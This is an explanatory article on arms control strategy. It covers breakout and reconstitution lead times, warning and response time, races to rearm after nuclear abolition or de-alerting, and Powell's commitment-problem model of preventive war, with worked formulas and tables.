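# Warning time and weaponisation lead time in arms control

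## Lead time, warning time and response time

Arms control agreements regulate some part of states' military power, such as the number, type, location or readiness of their weapons. An agreement can eliminate weapons, but most of the knowledge, materials, factories and trained people that went into them remain. A state that has never built a weapon but could do so has a latent capability. A state that has dismantled its weapons can attempt reconstitution, or rebuilding them from whatever it kept. Lead time is the time between a state's decision to build or rebuild a prohibited capability and the point at which it can use it. It affects whether a state gains from cheating, whether rivals attack early and whether a treaty lasts.

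Diplomats were already considering warning time in April 1952, when the United Nations Disarmament Commission received principles under which no state could prepare for war without others knowing "long before an offending State could start a war". Jerome Wiesner, an MIT laboratory director and member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, reprinted them in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "long before" doesn't specify how much warning a state needs, which depends on what the state would do with it.

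### The timeline of a breach

Suppose a government decides to break an arms control agreement. It recruits people, moves material and reopens a plant. At some point this work produces a first sign that an outsider could detect. More signs follow, until the evidence convinces the other side's leaders to act. They choose a response, which takes effect after a further delay. Meanwhile, the prohibited weapon is getting closer to use, and the most important question is whether it will be usable before the response takes effect.

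Two intervals decide this. The detection delay runs from the start of the breach until the other side has evidence it will act on. The response time is what the other side then needs to decide on an answer and make it effective. The answer comes in time only if

detection delay + response time < lead time.

The same condition can be stated in two other ways. The warning time, which is the lead time minus the detection delay, must exceed the response time. Equivalently, the other side must find the breach within the response window, which is the lead time minus the response time.

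In this example, the lead time is 12 months, the detection delay is 4 months and the response time is 6 months. The table gives invented dates for the intermediate steps, then shows a second case in which the lead time is 8 months and everything else stays the same.

| Event | Month, if the lead time is 12 | Month, if the lead time is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Government decides and starts preparing | 0 | 0 |
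| First detectable sign appears | 2 | 2 |
| Other side accepts the evidence | 4 | 4 |
| Other side chooses a response | 5 | 5 |
| Response takes effect | 10 | 10 |
| Weapon is usable | 12 | 8 |

With the longer lead time the response arrives with 2 months to spare. With the shorter one it arrives 2 months late. The lead time fell by a third, but the response window fell by two thirds, from 6 months to 2. To get back in time, the other side would have to find the breach in under 2 months, or answer it in under 4, or improve somewhat on both. (Both clocks start at the decision here. If a government spends months on permitted planning before its first prohibited act, an analyst has to count both intervals from the same point or the sum comes out wrong.)

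Robert Bowie, who directed Harvard's Center for International Affairs, argued in Daedalus that a party weighing an agreement has to estimate the chance that a breach escapes prompt detection, how far it would upset the military balance, and how quickly the victims could restore that balance. He thought it was a mistake to demand foolproof inspection, because a would-be violator is deterred if it believes the risk of discovery is too high for what it would gain. He also pointed out that inspectors have more chances to find an evasion that requires large-scale or prolonged work. Lead time and detection delay are therefore not independent. A shorter lead time leaves less time to respond and may also give inspectors fewer chances to discover the breach.

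Moving from a first sign to accepted evidence can be slow for reasons that have little to do with sensors. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls the Reagan administration's "Yellow Rain" allegations, which accused Moscow and its proxies of chemical and biological warfare in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many allies did not believe them. Roberts adds that some governments find it easier to dispute the evidence than to agree to penalties. Under the definition used here, the detection delay continues until the evidence is accepted, even if one intelligence service has been certain for months.

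Bowie suggested shortening response time by letting the parties to a treaty judge suspicious data themselves, rather than requiring them to wait for an international tribunal to find a violation proved. They could then announce protective counter-measures at once and offer to lift them when the suspected party demonstrates its innocence, which it can often do more easily than inspectors can establish its guilt. Treaty rules on where forces may go, or how ready they may be, also help because they make an otherwise ambiguous movement a clear breach.

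In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects the gains from evasion to outweigh the consequences. In a 1961 article that Roberts quotes at length, he divided responses into restorative measures, which return the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement, and punitive measures, which go further. A violator who expects only restoration has little to lose, and Iklé summarised the cheater's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He doubted that world opinion would punish violators, because violations would soon be forgotten, and he expected injured governments to hesitate where a strong reaction would endanger other policies they cared about more.

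The inequality therefore determines only whether the other side can deny the violator a period of unanswered advantage. A timely response can still be too mild to deter, and a heavy punishment can deter even if it would arrive late, provided the violator believes it will come. If the other side can respond only by building the same weapon from the same starting point, it cannot prevent a period of unanswered advantage. With equal lead times, it finishes later than the violator by the detection delay plus the time it spent choosing its response. In the 12-month example, it would finish in month 17, 5 months after the violator.

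### One weapon, several lead times

How long a state needs to get the bomb depends on which of at least four endpoints is meant. The first is enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion) for a single weapon. In nuclear policy, including the long dispute over Iran, breakout time usually means the time to this point, not to a finished bomb. The second endpoint is one working weapon. The time to reach it includes the weaponisation lead time, the last part of the lead time, in which a state turns a material or technical capability it already has into something it can use. The third is a deliverable force, which takes longer because it needs warheads that fit missiles or aircraft, with crews and a chain of command. The fourth is a force that changes the military balance, which usually takes the longest.

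Bowie leaned towards the later thresholds. He wrote in Daedalus that a violator has to think in terms of "usable weapons systems", and that parts of a system may give no real superiority. His example was nuclear material hidden before an agreement took effect. Inspectors would have very little chance of finding it, because it takes up little space and needs no continuing activity. Its importance depends on what else the owner must do to make it usable. Limits on delivery vehicles, which are much harder to evade secretly, can lengthen that work.

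The time needed to build a force that changes the balance also depends on how many weapons the other powers have kept. If they have almost none, a handful may be decisive, and this lead time shrinks to nearly the time needed to build the first few bombs. If they keep large forces, the violator needs a large programme. *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a Time magazine essay looking back on the origins of the strategic arms talks, gives this as the reasoning behind them: each side should keep enough weapons that only a violation "too large to be hidden" could overwhelm it. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), the economist Thomas Schelling similarly attributed Americans' complacency about the first Soviet satellite to a feeling that existing arsenals were big enough for a year or two's lead not to matter.

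A breakout figure means little without knowing which threshold it measures to, and the right threshold depends on the purpose of the response. A government that wants to prevent the material from being produced must respond within the shortest lead time, while one that only wants to preserve a balance of forces may have until the end of the longest.

### Secret and open breakout

Breakout means leaving an agreement's limits, secretly or openly, to gain an advantage before others can respond. A secret violator tries to lengthen one term of the inequality, the detection delay, but this usually means working on a small scale, in awkward places, with people it has to trust. An open violator gives up concealment, which cuts the detection delay to almost nothing, but it can then use every factory and specialist it has, so its lead time is probably shorter too.

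A violator can also combine concealment and open work by hiding the slow work and doing the final stage openly. If the government in the 12-month example conceals its first 9 months of work and does the last 3 in the open, a 6-month response that begins in month 9 takes effect in month 15. That is 3 months too late, although the total lead time has not changed.

Open departure from an agreement can be legal. Bowie thought it might be wise to let any party withdraw at any time, or after fairly brief notice, without giving a cause. He accepted that this would weaken the pressure to preserve the system, since a party could leave without breaking its word. But he wanted every government to remember that it had to be able to protect itself if the agreement collapsed, and he expected the right to withdraw to serve as a reminder. A notice period adds to the warning time only if the departing state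 stays within the agreement's limits until the period ends.

A breach does not always cause an agreement to collapse. After the Korean Armistice, the Communist side violated the armistice terms by bringing aircraft into North Korea, and the United States responded by suspending some of the restrictions on new weapons in South Korea. But the armistice was still in force when Bowie wrote.

### Why rivals would cooperate over time

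All this assumes that hostile states have some reason to limit themselves together, which was an uncomfortable claim to make in the 1950s. Its best-known statement is in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They saw the essential feature of arms control as the recognition of common interest, and of the possibility of "reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies" in military affairs. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), explains why this was bolder than it looks now. Even committed cold warriors could imagine negotiating with Moscow about something, but Schelling and Halperin located the shared interest in military policy itself, where most people expected the conflict to be sharpest. They also held that arms control and sound defence planning had largely the same objectives.

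The problem of surprise attack made this persuasive. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, Schelling later traced his interest in stability to the Gaither Committee's 1957 report and the 1958 Geneva conference on surprise attack. If a first strike can destroy many of the victim's bombers and missiles on the ground, the victim has to detect the attack, decide and launch before the attack arrives. New weapons, in Schelling's words, had "inhumanly compressed the time available to make the most terrible decisions". Each government also knows that the other is under the same time pressure, and may strike because it fears being struck, even if both would prefer peace. Such an attack is pre-emptive, because it responds to an attack thought to be imminent. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and its timescale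 may be years.

Both sides can benefit from slowing decisions in a crisis, even if they don't trust each other. Schelling proposed forces that are good at waiting out a crisis, surviving an attack and retaliating afterwards, but not especially good at starting a war. A government with such forces does not need to act on the first ambiguous warning. He noted that the policy is worth more if the enemy follows it too, so both have a reason to cooperate.

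Jervis later thought that arms controllers had overemphasised surprise. He found it hard to name a war in which both sides, just after it began, would have wanted to return to the earlier peace. He argued that states mostly fight over political aims and that arms control theory had neglected preventive war. That seems right as history, though wars before 1945 are weaker evidence about weapons that arrive within minutes. His argument is also a reason to study lead times of months and years as well as missile flight times.

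### Three kinds of stability

The security dilemma underlies both timescales. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as the problem that many of the means by which a state tries to become safer make other states less safe. The strongest driver of the dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it kept to an agreement while the other side defected. If that harm would be ruinous, the state has to defect early, on thin evidence, but if it would be bearable, the state has what Jervis calls "a margin of time and error" and can choose after it has seen the other's move. Before the hydrogen bomb was built, American officials disagreed about how much harm a Soviet lead would do. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that one would make catastrophe all but certain.

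Writers on arms control use "stability" for several different things, and *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* finds that they never settled on one definition of strategic stability. Three conditions are worth distinguishing. A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking or arming first. An arms competition is stable when one side's preparations do not force the other into ever larger ones. Jervis connects this with the advantage of defence over attack. Where defence is cheaper, each reaction is smaller than the move that provoked it, and the reactions eventually die out. A treaty is durable when each party continues to prefer compliance to breakout or withdrawal as conditions change.

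A shorter lead time can make an agreement more durable but a confrontation more dangerous. Bowie mentions a scheme in which states deposit their weapons in international stockpiles on their own territory, which would make reconstitution very fast. If one party reclaimed its weapons, the others could quickly do the same, so a breach would gain little and each party could safely remain in the agreement. This also weakens the case for hidden reserves. In a confrontation, however, each government would have a reason to reach its depot first, at least if a few days of sole possession would be enough for a disarming strike.

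If the parties destroy their weapons and the plants that made them, nobody can arm during a crisis, which removes the temptation to try. Outsiders also have longer to notice a rebuilding programme. But any honest party that would respond by rebuilding now needs longer to respond, and a small hidden stock matters far more. Schelling warned that an arms race starting from few weapons might be fiercer than one starting from many. A government that suspects a hidden stock may then have good reason to leave the treaty early, while it could still rebuild in time.

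## Races to rearm or return to alert

A treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would face its hardest test if two of its major parties went to war, or thought they were about to. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, complained that he had found no mention of this case in the new writing on abolition. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but the United States invented, built and used them before the Second World War ended. States in a future war would have a head start because the weapons have already been invented.

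### Schelling's nervous world

Schelling's argument starts from what he called a mobilisation base, meaning the people, laboratories, equipment and material a state could use to make weapons if it decided to. He wrote that Switzerland doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. Similarly, the useful answer to whether a country "has the bomb" is a schedule of how many weapons it could produce, of what explosive power, and by when. The United States needed about five years to build its first two weapons. Schelling guessed that India, having already produced weapons, might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies.

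Abolition would lengthen these rearmament schedules but not eliminate them, and inspectors could not be sure of finding hidden material. Schelling thought that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his refrigerator's freezer, or could be hidden at the bottom of a well, where the water would shield it from radiation detectors. A government hiding it would only have to worry about exposure by a whistle-blower.

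Each responsible government would therefore want fissile material within reach in a crisis, and would have to assume the others did too. Once war looked likely, each would expect its rivals to start rearming and would start too. The first to finish would have an opportunity that might last only weeks. It could use its first weapons on the enemy's laboratories and material stores while it built more and demanded surrender. It could also threaten such an attack unless the enemy let in teams to find and wreck its programme, or strike the enemy's leaders. Schelling noted that all of these would be in the interest of self-defence. Governments that foresaw the danger would prepare in peacetime, with rebuilding plans, practice drills and lists of one another's nuclear sites to attack. He concluded that this would be "a nervous world" in which "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis".

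Schelling had been making parts of this case for half a century. In his Daedalus article, he warned that arms races could follow total disarmament, and that "a violent reversal" could follow a good start towards it. A calculation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1960) shows why he worried about low numbers of missiles. Suppose a country can deter a surprise attack only if 100 of its missiles would survive, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs slightly more than 200 to bring the expected number of survivors below 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A state that cheats on a high limit, or races past it, must therefore build many more missiles before it can disarm its rival than it would under a low limit.

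The model is crude. It assumes that the attacker either fires everything at once or cannot see which targets it has already hit, and Schelling did not think the model made a strong case for arms races. But it shows numerically why a hidden stock matters more when arsenals are small.

In 1962 Thomas Schelling published "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" in Foreign Affairs, whose title implies that deterrence would still matter after the last weapon was gone. The fullest assessment of whether rearmament capacities could keep a disarmed world stable is *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010) by Christopher Ford, a Hudson Institute fellow who had been the American special representative for nuclear nonproliferation. Ford presents the "nervous world" passage as a summary of Schelling's article. He also discusses the strategist Herman Kahn, who feared that the side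 ahead in a rearmament race might feel it was performing a public service by destroying its opponent before a balance of terror returned.

### How long a monopoly lasts

How much the winner of such a race gains depends partly on how long it is the only armed state. Suppose A starts rearming on day 0, and B starts as soon as it has evidence it will act on. A has its first weapon at the end of its lead time. B has one after the detection delay plus its own lead time. The difference is the length of A's monopoly:

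A's monopoly = B's lead time + detection delay − A's lead time.

If states A and B each need 90 days to rearm and B detects A's programme after 30, A is armed on day 90 and B on day 120, so A's monopoly lasts 30 days. If a treaty has destroyed so much equipment that each needs 900 days, A is armed on day 900 and B on day 930, and the monopoly is still 30 days. When lead times are equal, the length of the monopoly depends only on how long B takes to detect A's programme and choose its response.

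The table adds some unequal cases. The last column gives B's warning time.

| Case | A's lead time (days) | B's lead time (days) | Detection delay (days) | A's monopoly (days) | B's warning time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and short | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Equal and long | 900 | 900 | 30 | 30 | 870 |
| Slower detection | 90 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| B takes twice as long | 90 | 180 | 30 | 120 | 60 |
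| B takes twice as long, from a lower base | 900 | 1,800 | 30 | 930 | 870 |
| B takes half as long | 90 | 45 | 30 | None: B is armed 15 days before A | 60 |

Longer lead times help by leaving more time for other responses, or for the crisis to pass. An economic or conventional military response that takes 180 days to work would arrive 120 days too late in the first case and 690 days early in the second. However, longer lead times don't shorten the monopoly, and they can lengthen it. If one state is twice as fast as another, a treaty that multiplies both lead times by ten also multiplies the gap between them by ten. In the last row, the faster state can let its rival start first and still win the race, which is reassuring if the faster state is content with the treaty but alarming if it isn't.

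The formula also assumes that A does not attack B's programme. If A bombs B's plants and sets the work back by 200 days, a 30-day monopoly becomes a 230-day one, and A can use the extra time to bomb the plants again. Schelling's fear of attacks on rebuilding sites is the most serious part of his argument, because a short monopoly may be all that A needs if it can destroy B's sites.

The value of a monopoly also depends on how fast each side builds more weapons after its first. Suppose each side in the 90-day case completes another every ten days. A has three weapons before day 120, when B finishes its first and A its fourth. A's lead remains three weapons, but the ratio falls from 4:1 that day to 13:10 three months later. A government intent on exploiting its lead would be under pressure to do so early.

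### Deterrence by the capacity to rebuild

The idea that a capacity to rebuild could keep the peace is older than Schelling's objection to it. Ford traces it to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, the first serious American plan for controlling atomic energy. Under the plan, an international authority would own all dangerous nuclear plants, but it could not defend a plant against the host country. The report therefore proposed spreading similar plants among several countries, so that if one seized the plants on its soil, the others could do the same. In terms of the formula, this gives the parties similar lead times. It also cuts the detection delay to almost nothing, because everyone would notice the seizure of an internationally run plant.

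Jonathan Schell gave the idea its best-known form in *The Abolition* (1984). He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without founding a world government, which he saw no sign that states would accept. Since nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make the weapons, he proposed using it as a deterrent. An abolition treaty would permit considerable preparations for manufacture and regulate how ready each party could be. A state that broke the treaty by rearming would then provoke its rivals to do the same and gain no lasting advantage. Schell wrote, "Factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." He thought the main test of such a world was whether any state could defeat or blackmail another by rearming suddenly or secretly, or by military action. He also wanted the parties to keep strong, tested defences against the small, untested force that a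 cheat could assemble.

Later versions kept more of the weapon in existence. Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on "virtual nuclear arsenals", would have let states keep missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and warheads, all stored separately, so that they could rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. A 1993 RAND study had described major powers able to rebuild many hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, within months. The two proposals share a name, but Mazarr's states could rearm within an ordinary diplomatic crisis, while RAND's would probably need a long one.

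James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, points out in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* (2016) that virtual abolition appeals to the same "realist self-help arguments" that people usually raise against disarmament. Each state would protect itself by keeping the means to rearm. Acton asks when states would have little incentive to rearm merely because an adversary might. By the monopoly formula, those conditions would have to include similar lead times, quick detection and rearmament sites that can survive an attack.

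Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist theorist of international politics, objected in Mazarr's book that factories cannot deter other factories from producing, because only their products deter. He expected states to worry constantly about falling behind in the ability to rearm, and he thought no ally would trust a promise of protection from a country without weapons. He also raised a Cold War problem known as the "Hamburg grab", in which an aggressor seizes a city and stops before its victim has rearmed. The victim would then have to threaten nuclear war to recover something worth far less than it would lose in the war. His first objection sets the standard too high, since Schell's proposal only had to convince a violator that its advantage would soon end. The Hamburg grab is a stronger objection, because the violator could keep the city after its advantage had gone.

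Mazarr answered the fear of pre-emption by saying that states were very unlikely to adopt doctrines of launching weapons as they reassembled them. Ford questions the basis for this confidence. If the slower state's rebuilding sites are open to attack, the faster state has a strong reason to strike, whatever its doctrine.

The most direct answer to Schelling was *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass 2009), a guest post by Alex Bollfrass of the Stimson Center on the blog of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Bollfrass denied that a country could rule the world with a few bombs. Drawing on Ward Wilson's work, he argued that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, which has never won a war, and that a small number of them would do little to defeat an army. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the fighting ended only when the Confederate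 armies faced certain defeat. He also thought that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to a weapon. He expected the major powers to disarm only after their relations had improved and they had agreed on a swift conventional response to violations. A government in that world would weigh the disadvantages of rearming before it joined any race.

This weakens Schelling's claim that every crisis would become nuclear. It is a weaker objection to the scenario he described first, in which the winner of the race to rearm attacks laboratories and stores of material rather than cities or armies. A few bombs might work well against such targets, especially those that conventional weapons could not reach. Bollfrass is right that states would be on better terms when they signed an abolition treaty, but the treaty would also have to hold after relations worsened.

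The promised conventional response is the best part of his reply, and the part that long lead times help most. Such a response is easy to imagine against a small state, but the 1993 RAND study found it very hard to imagine against China or Russia. Ford concludes that abolition among major powers would have to rely heavily on the threat to rearm. In a 2012 Brookings paper, Michael O'Hanlon wanted an abolition treaty to include clear rules for how major powers might rearm after a violation. Such rules could help victims decide faster, but could also give a state that wanted to rearm a procedure to exploit.

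Schelling thought some restraint was possible. Former nuclear powers might make it known that they would promptly rearm if another state did, which is close to Schell's proposal. They might even negotiate a crash "rearmament agreement" during a crisis, with each building a minimum deterrent under the inspections already in place for disarmament. He thought it "might, just might" work.

### What a stable capacity to rearm would require

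Ford examined what a state would have to do to keep a deliberate rebuilding capacity that supported the peace. First, the capacity would have to survive attack. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz thought modern tunnelling made this feasible, because a state could divide its facilities among deep, hardened sites. Ford agreed that tunnels would protect individual facilities but doubted that they would protect the whole system. To stop an armed missile submarine on patrol from firing, an enemy has to find and destroy the submarine or its missile. If the submarine is disarmed, the defender also has to protect the warhead assembly plant, the missile store, the loading equipment, the port, the route to the sea and the communications that connect them, because disabling any one of these could prevent the submarine from being rearmed and used.

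Under an abolition treaty, inspectors would need to know where the rebuilding plants are and what they hold, but the same information would help an attacker target them. Mazarr accepted that verification and survivability "trade off fairly directly" and was not sure that anyone could resolve the conflict. Secrecy might protect the sites, but it would also lengthen the detection delay. Ford notes one possible benefit of the need for tunnels and spare plants. Only a few rich states could afford them, so the practice might not spread far.

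Matching lead times is harder still, because states begin with different weapons, factories and habits. Acton, Edward Ifft and John McLaughlin pointed out that Russia continually remanufactures its warheads, whereas the United States made its warheads once and then monitored and maintained them. Russia can therefore probably make far more plutonium pits (the cores of nuclear weapons) each year. A treaty that closed this gap would still have to deal with missiles, trained crews, command systems, and even conventional weapons that could damage a rival's plants. Mazarr also worried that dictatorships might rearm faster than democracies, where legislatures and pressure groups can obstruct a decision to rearm.

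Even if all parties could rearm equally fast, each would gain by preparing to move faster than the others, for instance by designing warheads for quick assembly or by making and storing parts in advance. The parties could end up in an arms race over the speed of rearmament while none of them had a weapon. Governments could in principle agree on common standards, but to check compliance they would need to see one another's most secret designs and military procedures, a difficulty Ford calls "somewhere beyond daunting".

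Matching also assumes that governments know their own lead times, and American experience suggests that they may not. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the country's plutonium pits, closed in 1989 partway through production for a submarine missile warhead, the W-88. Los Alamos National Laboratory took over the work, delivered its first new pit in 2003 and did not get one through official quality review until 2007. It had to develop new ways of machining and welding under modern safety rules. It also cast its pits, whereas Rocky Flats had wrought them, and this slightly changed how they performed. Around the same time, engineers refurbishing another warhead found that nobody could make a classified material known as Fogbank any more. Officials had kept few records, and nearly all the experts had retired or left. The laboratories recovered the process in 2008, but at first the scientists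 didn't know which change had made it work.

These delays probably overstate how long a determined state would need to build a first bomb. The laboratories were trying to match exacting modern designs without nuclear tests, and they had thousands of other warheads to rely on in the meantime. American scientists of the 1940s built working weapons with primitive calculating equipment. One expert asked Ford whether the aim was to rebuild an F-22 fighter or "just a biplane". A crude bomb could take years less to build than a modern missile warhead, so a government that planned to rebuild only modern warheads might lose the race to a rival that settled for a crude bomb.

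Skills fade without practice, so a state would also need to rehearse rearmament. In a tense period, its rivals could mistake the rehearsal for actual rearmament and start rearming themselves. The first state would then see a genuine rearmament programme on the other side. Better sensors shorten the detection delay but do not prevent this, because the danger is that a state will mistake a permitted activity for a forbidden one.

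Governments are usually reluctant to accept evidence of a breach, and they would be more reluctant here because a finding could lead to nuclear rearmament around the world. The weapons inspector David Kay expected intense pressure to explain such evidence away, and recalled that Allied inspectors had ignored German breaches of the Versailles treaty. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND authors, doubted that an American president would restart production over anything less than an extraordinary threat. If both sides need the same time to rearm, each day that a government delays its response gives the violator another day of nuclear monopoly.

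Missile defences might offset some of the delay. If the violator needs ten weapons to get one through, it will take longer to build a useful force than to build a first bomb. But the violator's own defences could stop the small force that its victims rebuild.

Some states might break out even if all these arrangements worked. Schell's scheme deters a state that wants a nuclear advantage over others, but a state that fears a much stronger conventional army may prefer a world in which everyone has nuclear weapons to one in which nobody does. Its neighbours' promise to rearm would then not deter it, because it could accept the result. Ford found little discussion of this problem in the literature.

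Ford still did not reject the policy of deliberately keeping a capacity to rebuild weapons. Enrichment and reprocessing plants can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs, and their spread is giving more countries a latent weapons capability whether or not anyone plans for it. In 1993 the CIA director James Woolsey said there was little difference between weapons India and Pakistan had assembled and weapons they could assemble within days. Ford thought that in such a world the policy might be the "least worst" choice for former nuclear powers. He was more confident that it could make partial reductions safer, because a country that can make new warheads needs fewer in reserve.

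### Taking existing weapons off alert

States that keep their weapons but make them slower to launch could face a similar race to return them to alert. A missile on high alert can launch within minutes of an order, in time to escape a first strike, but leaders may have to act on a warning that turns out to be false. If a missile needs hours or days of preparation, no one can launch it by mistake within minutes, and leaders have time to discover that a warning is false.

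Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, spent much of his career arguing for this change. He held that forces with strong incentives to launch on warning would probably do so, whatever official policy required. In a 1997 *Scientific American* article with Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, he proposed that crews pin open a safety switch in land-based missiles, so that the motors could not ignite until someone visited the silo, and move the warheads of other missiles into storage. Crews can remove the pins in hours, but returning stored warheads to a large force takes days or more.

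Governments have only partly reduced the alert levels of their nuclear forces. The United States took its bombers off constant alert in 1991, and Britain has said since 1998 that its patrolling submarine would need several days' notice to fire. But the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 about 2,100 warheads were still on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them American or Russian. China long stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, though the institute thought China might have begun to keep some on missiles in peacetime.

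Critics accept that lower alert makes a mistaken launch less likely outside a crisis, but they worry that in a crisis each side would fear that the other will get ready first. The usual precedent is 1914, when Germany's war plan required it to win in the west before Russia had finished mobilising. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reprints a passage from *Arms and Influence* in which Schelling describes railways and army reserves as a machine that was both hard and dangerous to stop once it was moving.

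The monopoly formula applies here with hours in place of days. If each side needs 24 hours to return its missiles to alert and takes 6 hours to notice that the other has begun, the side that starts first gains a 6-hour lead in ready weapons. That lead becomes a monopoly only if the other side has no weapons that can survive an attack and fire back. A few submarines hidden at sea, even if they need a day's notice to fire, would remove most of the reason to attack during those 6 hours. Blair himself insisted that forces off alert must be able to ride out a nuclear attack and recover afterwards.

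Storage can undermine that condition. Schelling pointed out that if warheads and missiles are in different places, an enemy can disable the weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the transport between them. American planners had spent years dispersing missiles so that one attacking warhead could not destroy two of them, and a central warhead store would reverse that work. If international inspectors supervised the store, its location would not be secret. Blair also acknowledged this danger, which arises because there would be fewer stores than launchers. Pinning a switch in scattered, hardened silos does not create the same danger, so the method matters at least as much as the number of hours it adds.

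Blair did not share the fear of a race, because he expected forces to return to readiness gradually. He thought the first ones back on alert, together with invulnerable inactive weapons, would act as "ballast" and steady the later stages. Ford called this an astonishing concession, because if ready weapons provide the ballast, it is hard to see why anyone should take them off alert. That is a fair objection to removing every weapon from readiness, but a weaker one to a policy that keeps a small, secure force ready and slows down the rest. Blair also noted that Soviet forces had raised their alert level in several Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing. This example both helps and hurts his case, because an unnoticed alert provokes no response at the time but can give the side that raised it a long head start.

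Even a successful return to alert is hard to sustain, a problem Schelling called "fatigue". A government that receives a warning can put more bombers in the air and keep crews on duty around the clock, but only for a few days. The enemy may wait until the fuel is gone and the pilots are tired, and a government that expects this may decide to attack while its forces are most ready. People who have lost the habit of handling nuclear weapons also make more mistakes. In 2007 an American bomber flew across the United States with nuclear-armed cruise missiles that nobody knew were on board, and Air Force investigators blamed a loss of attention to the nuclear mission since the end of the Cold War.

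To deal with fatigue, Schelling proposed accepting a lower peak of readiness that crews could hold for longer, and using that time to negotiate. The two sides would have a few days to agree on limits that let both stand down, and would need a way to verify those limits immediately. He therefore wanted governments to work out possible terms in advance and to station inspectors with their own communications on each other's territory before any crisis, since there might be no time to choose, brief and transport them once one began.

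## Preventive attack before a weapon is ready

A government that discovers a rival's weapons programme can protest, impose sanctions, start its own programme or attack. Attacking is usually safest before the rival finishes its first weapon. The lead time that gives other states a chance to respond peacefully therefore also gives them a chance to attack, and a state that builds slowly and openly may provoke an attack.

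### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

War destroys part of what two states are fighting over, so there is almost always some division of it that both would prefer to fighting. They may fail to agree on one because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, concentrates on a different obstacle, which is that nobody can force a state to keep a bargain that it later has the power to break. This obstacle remains even when both sides know everything relevant about each other.

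Suppose one state will have a bomb in two years, and its rival could probably win a war today. To prevent that war, the first state must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could expect to get from fighting. It can make some concessions now, but much of what it offers would have to come after it has the bomb, when it will have little reason to keep its promise. The rival can foresee this and may attack while it still has the advantage.

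Powell shows that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning whatever is left once each side has received what it could secure by force. In his preventive war model, if governments care about the future almost as much as the present, war follows when

D(1 − d) > d,

where D is the increase in the rising state's chance of victory and d is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. If war would destroy 20 per cent, D has to exceed 25 percentage points. Speed matters too, because the comparison is made period by period. A declining state can accept many small shifts that it would fight to prevent if they came all at once, as they might with a first nuclear weapon.

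Better information doesn't solve this problem and can make the war start sooner. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, whose leaders became more willing to fight as they grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, because they concluded that they could not accommodate him.

He also describes a motive for war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a government may decide that one war would be cheaper than paying indefinitely. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the permanent cost of being ready to answer a Soviet attack instantly would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Watching a rival that has only a latent capability should cost much less, but that cost also continues indefinitely.

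### A simplified condition for war

A simplified version of Powell's argument shows where lead time matters. It gives the whole future a value of 1 and divides it at the moment the weapon becomes usable. The period after that moment has weight b, and the period before it has weight 1 − b.

If the declining state fights now, it wins everything with probability p and pays a cost c, so it expects p − c. Once the weapon exists, its chance of winning has fallen by D, and fighting would be worth only p − D − c. The rising state then has to offer it no more than that. Before the weapon exists, the most the rising state can hand over is everything, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most (1 − b) + b(p − D − c) to the declining state, and it prefers to fight if

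p − c > (1 − b) + b(p − D − c).

This rearranges to

bD > (1 − b)(1 − p + c).

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting. The right side is the most the rising state can concede in advance, beyond what the declining state could get by fighting. With p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, a fall of about 0.06 in the declining state's chance of victory is enough to cause war if b is 0.9. If b is 0.6, the fall has to be about 0.33.

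A longer lead time lowers b, because more of the future comes before the weapon is ready. If a government values each year 5 per cent less than the one before, b is about 0.9 for a lead time of two years and 0.6 for ten.

| Lead time (years) | b | Critical shift if the rising state keeps the gains from peace | Critical shift if the declining state keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
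| 2 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

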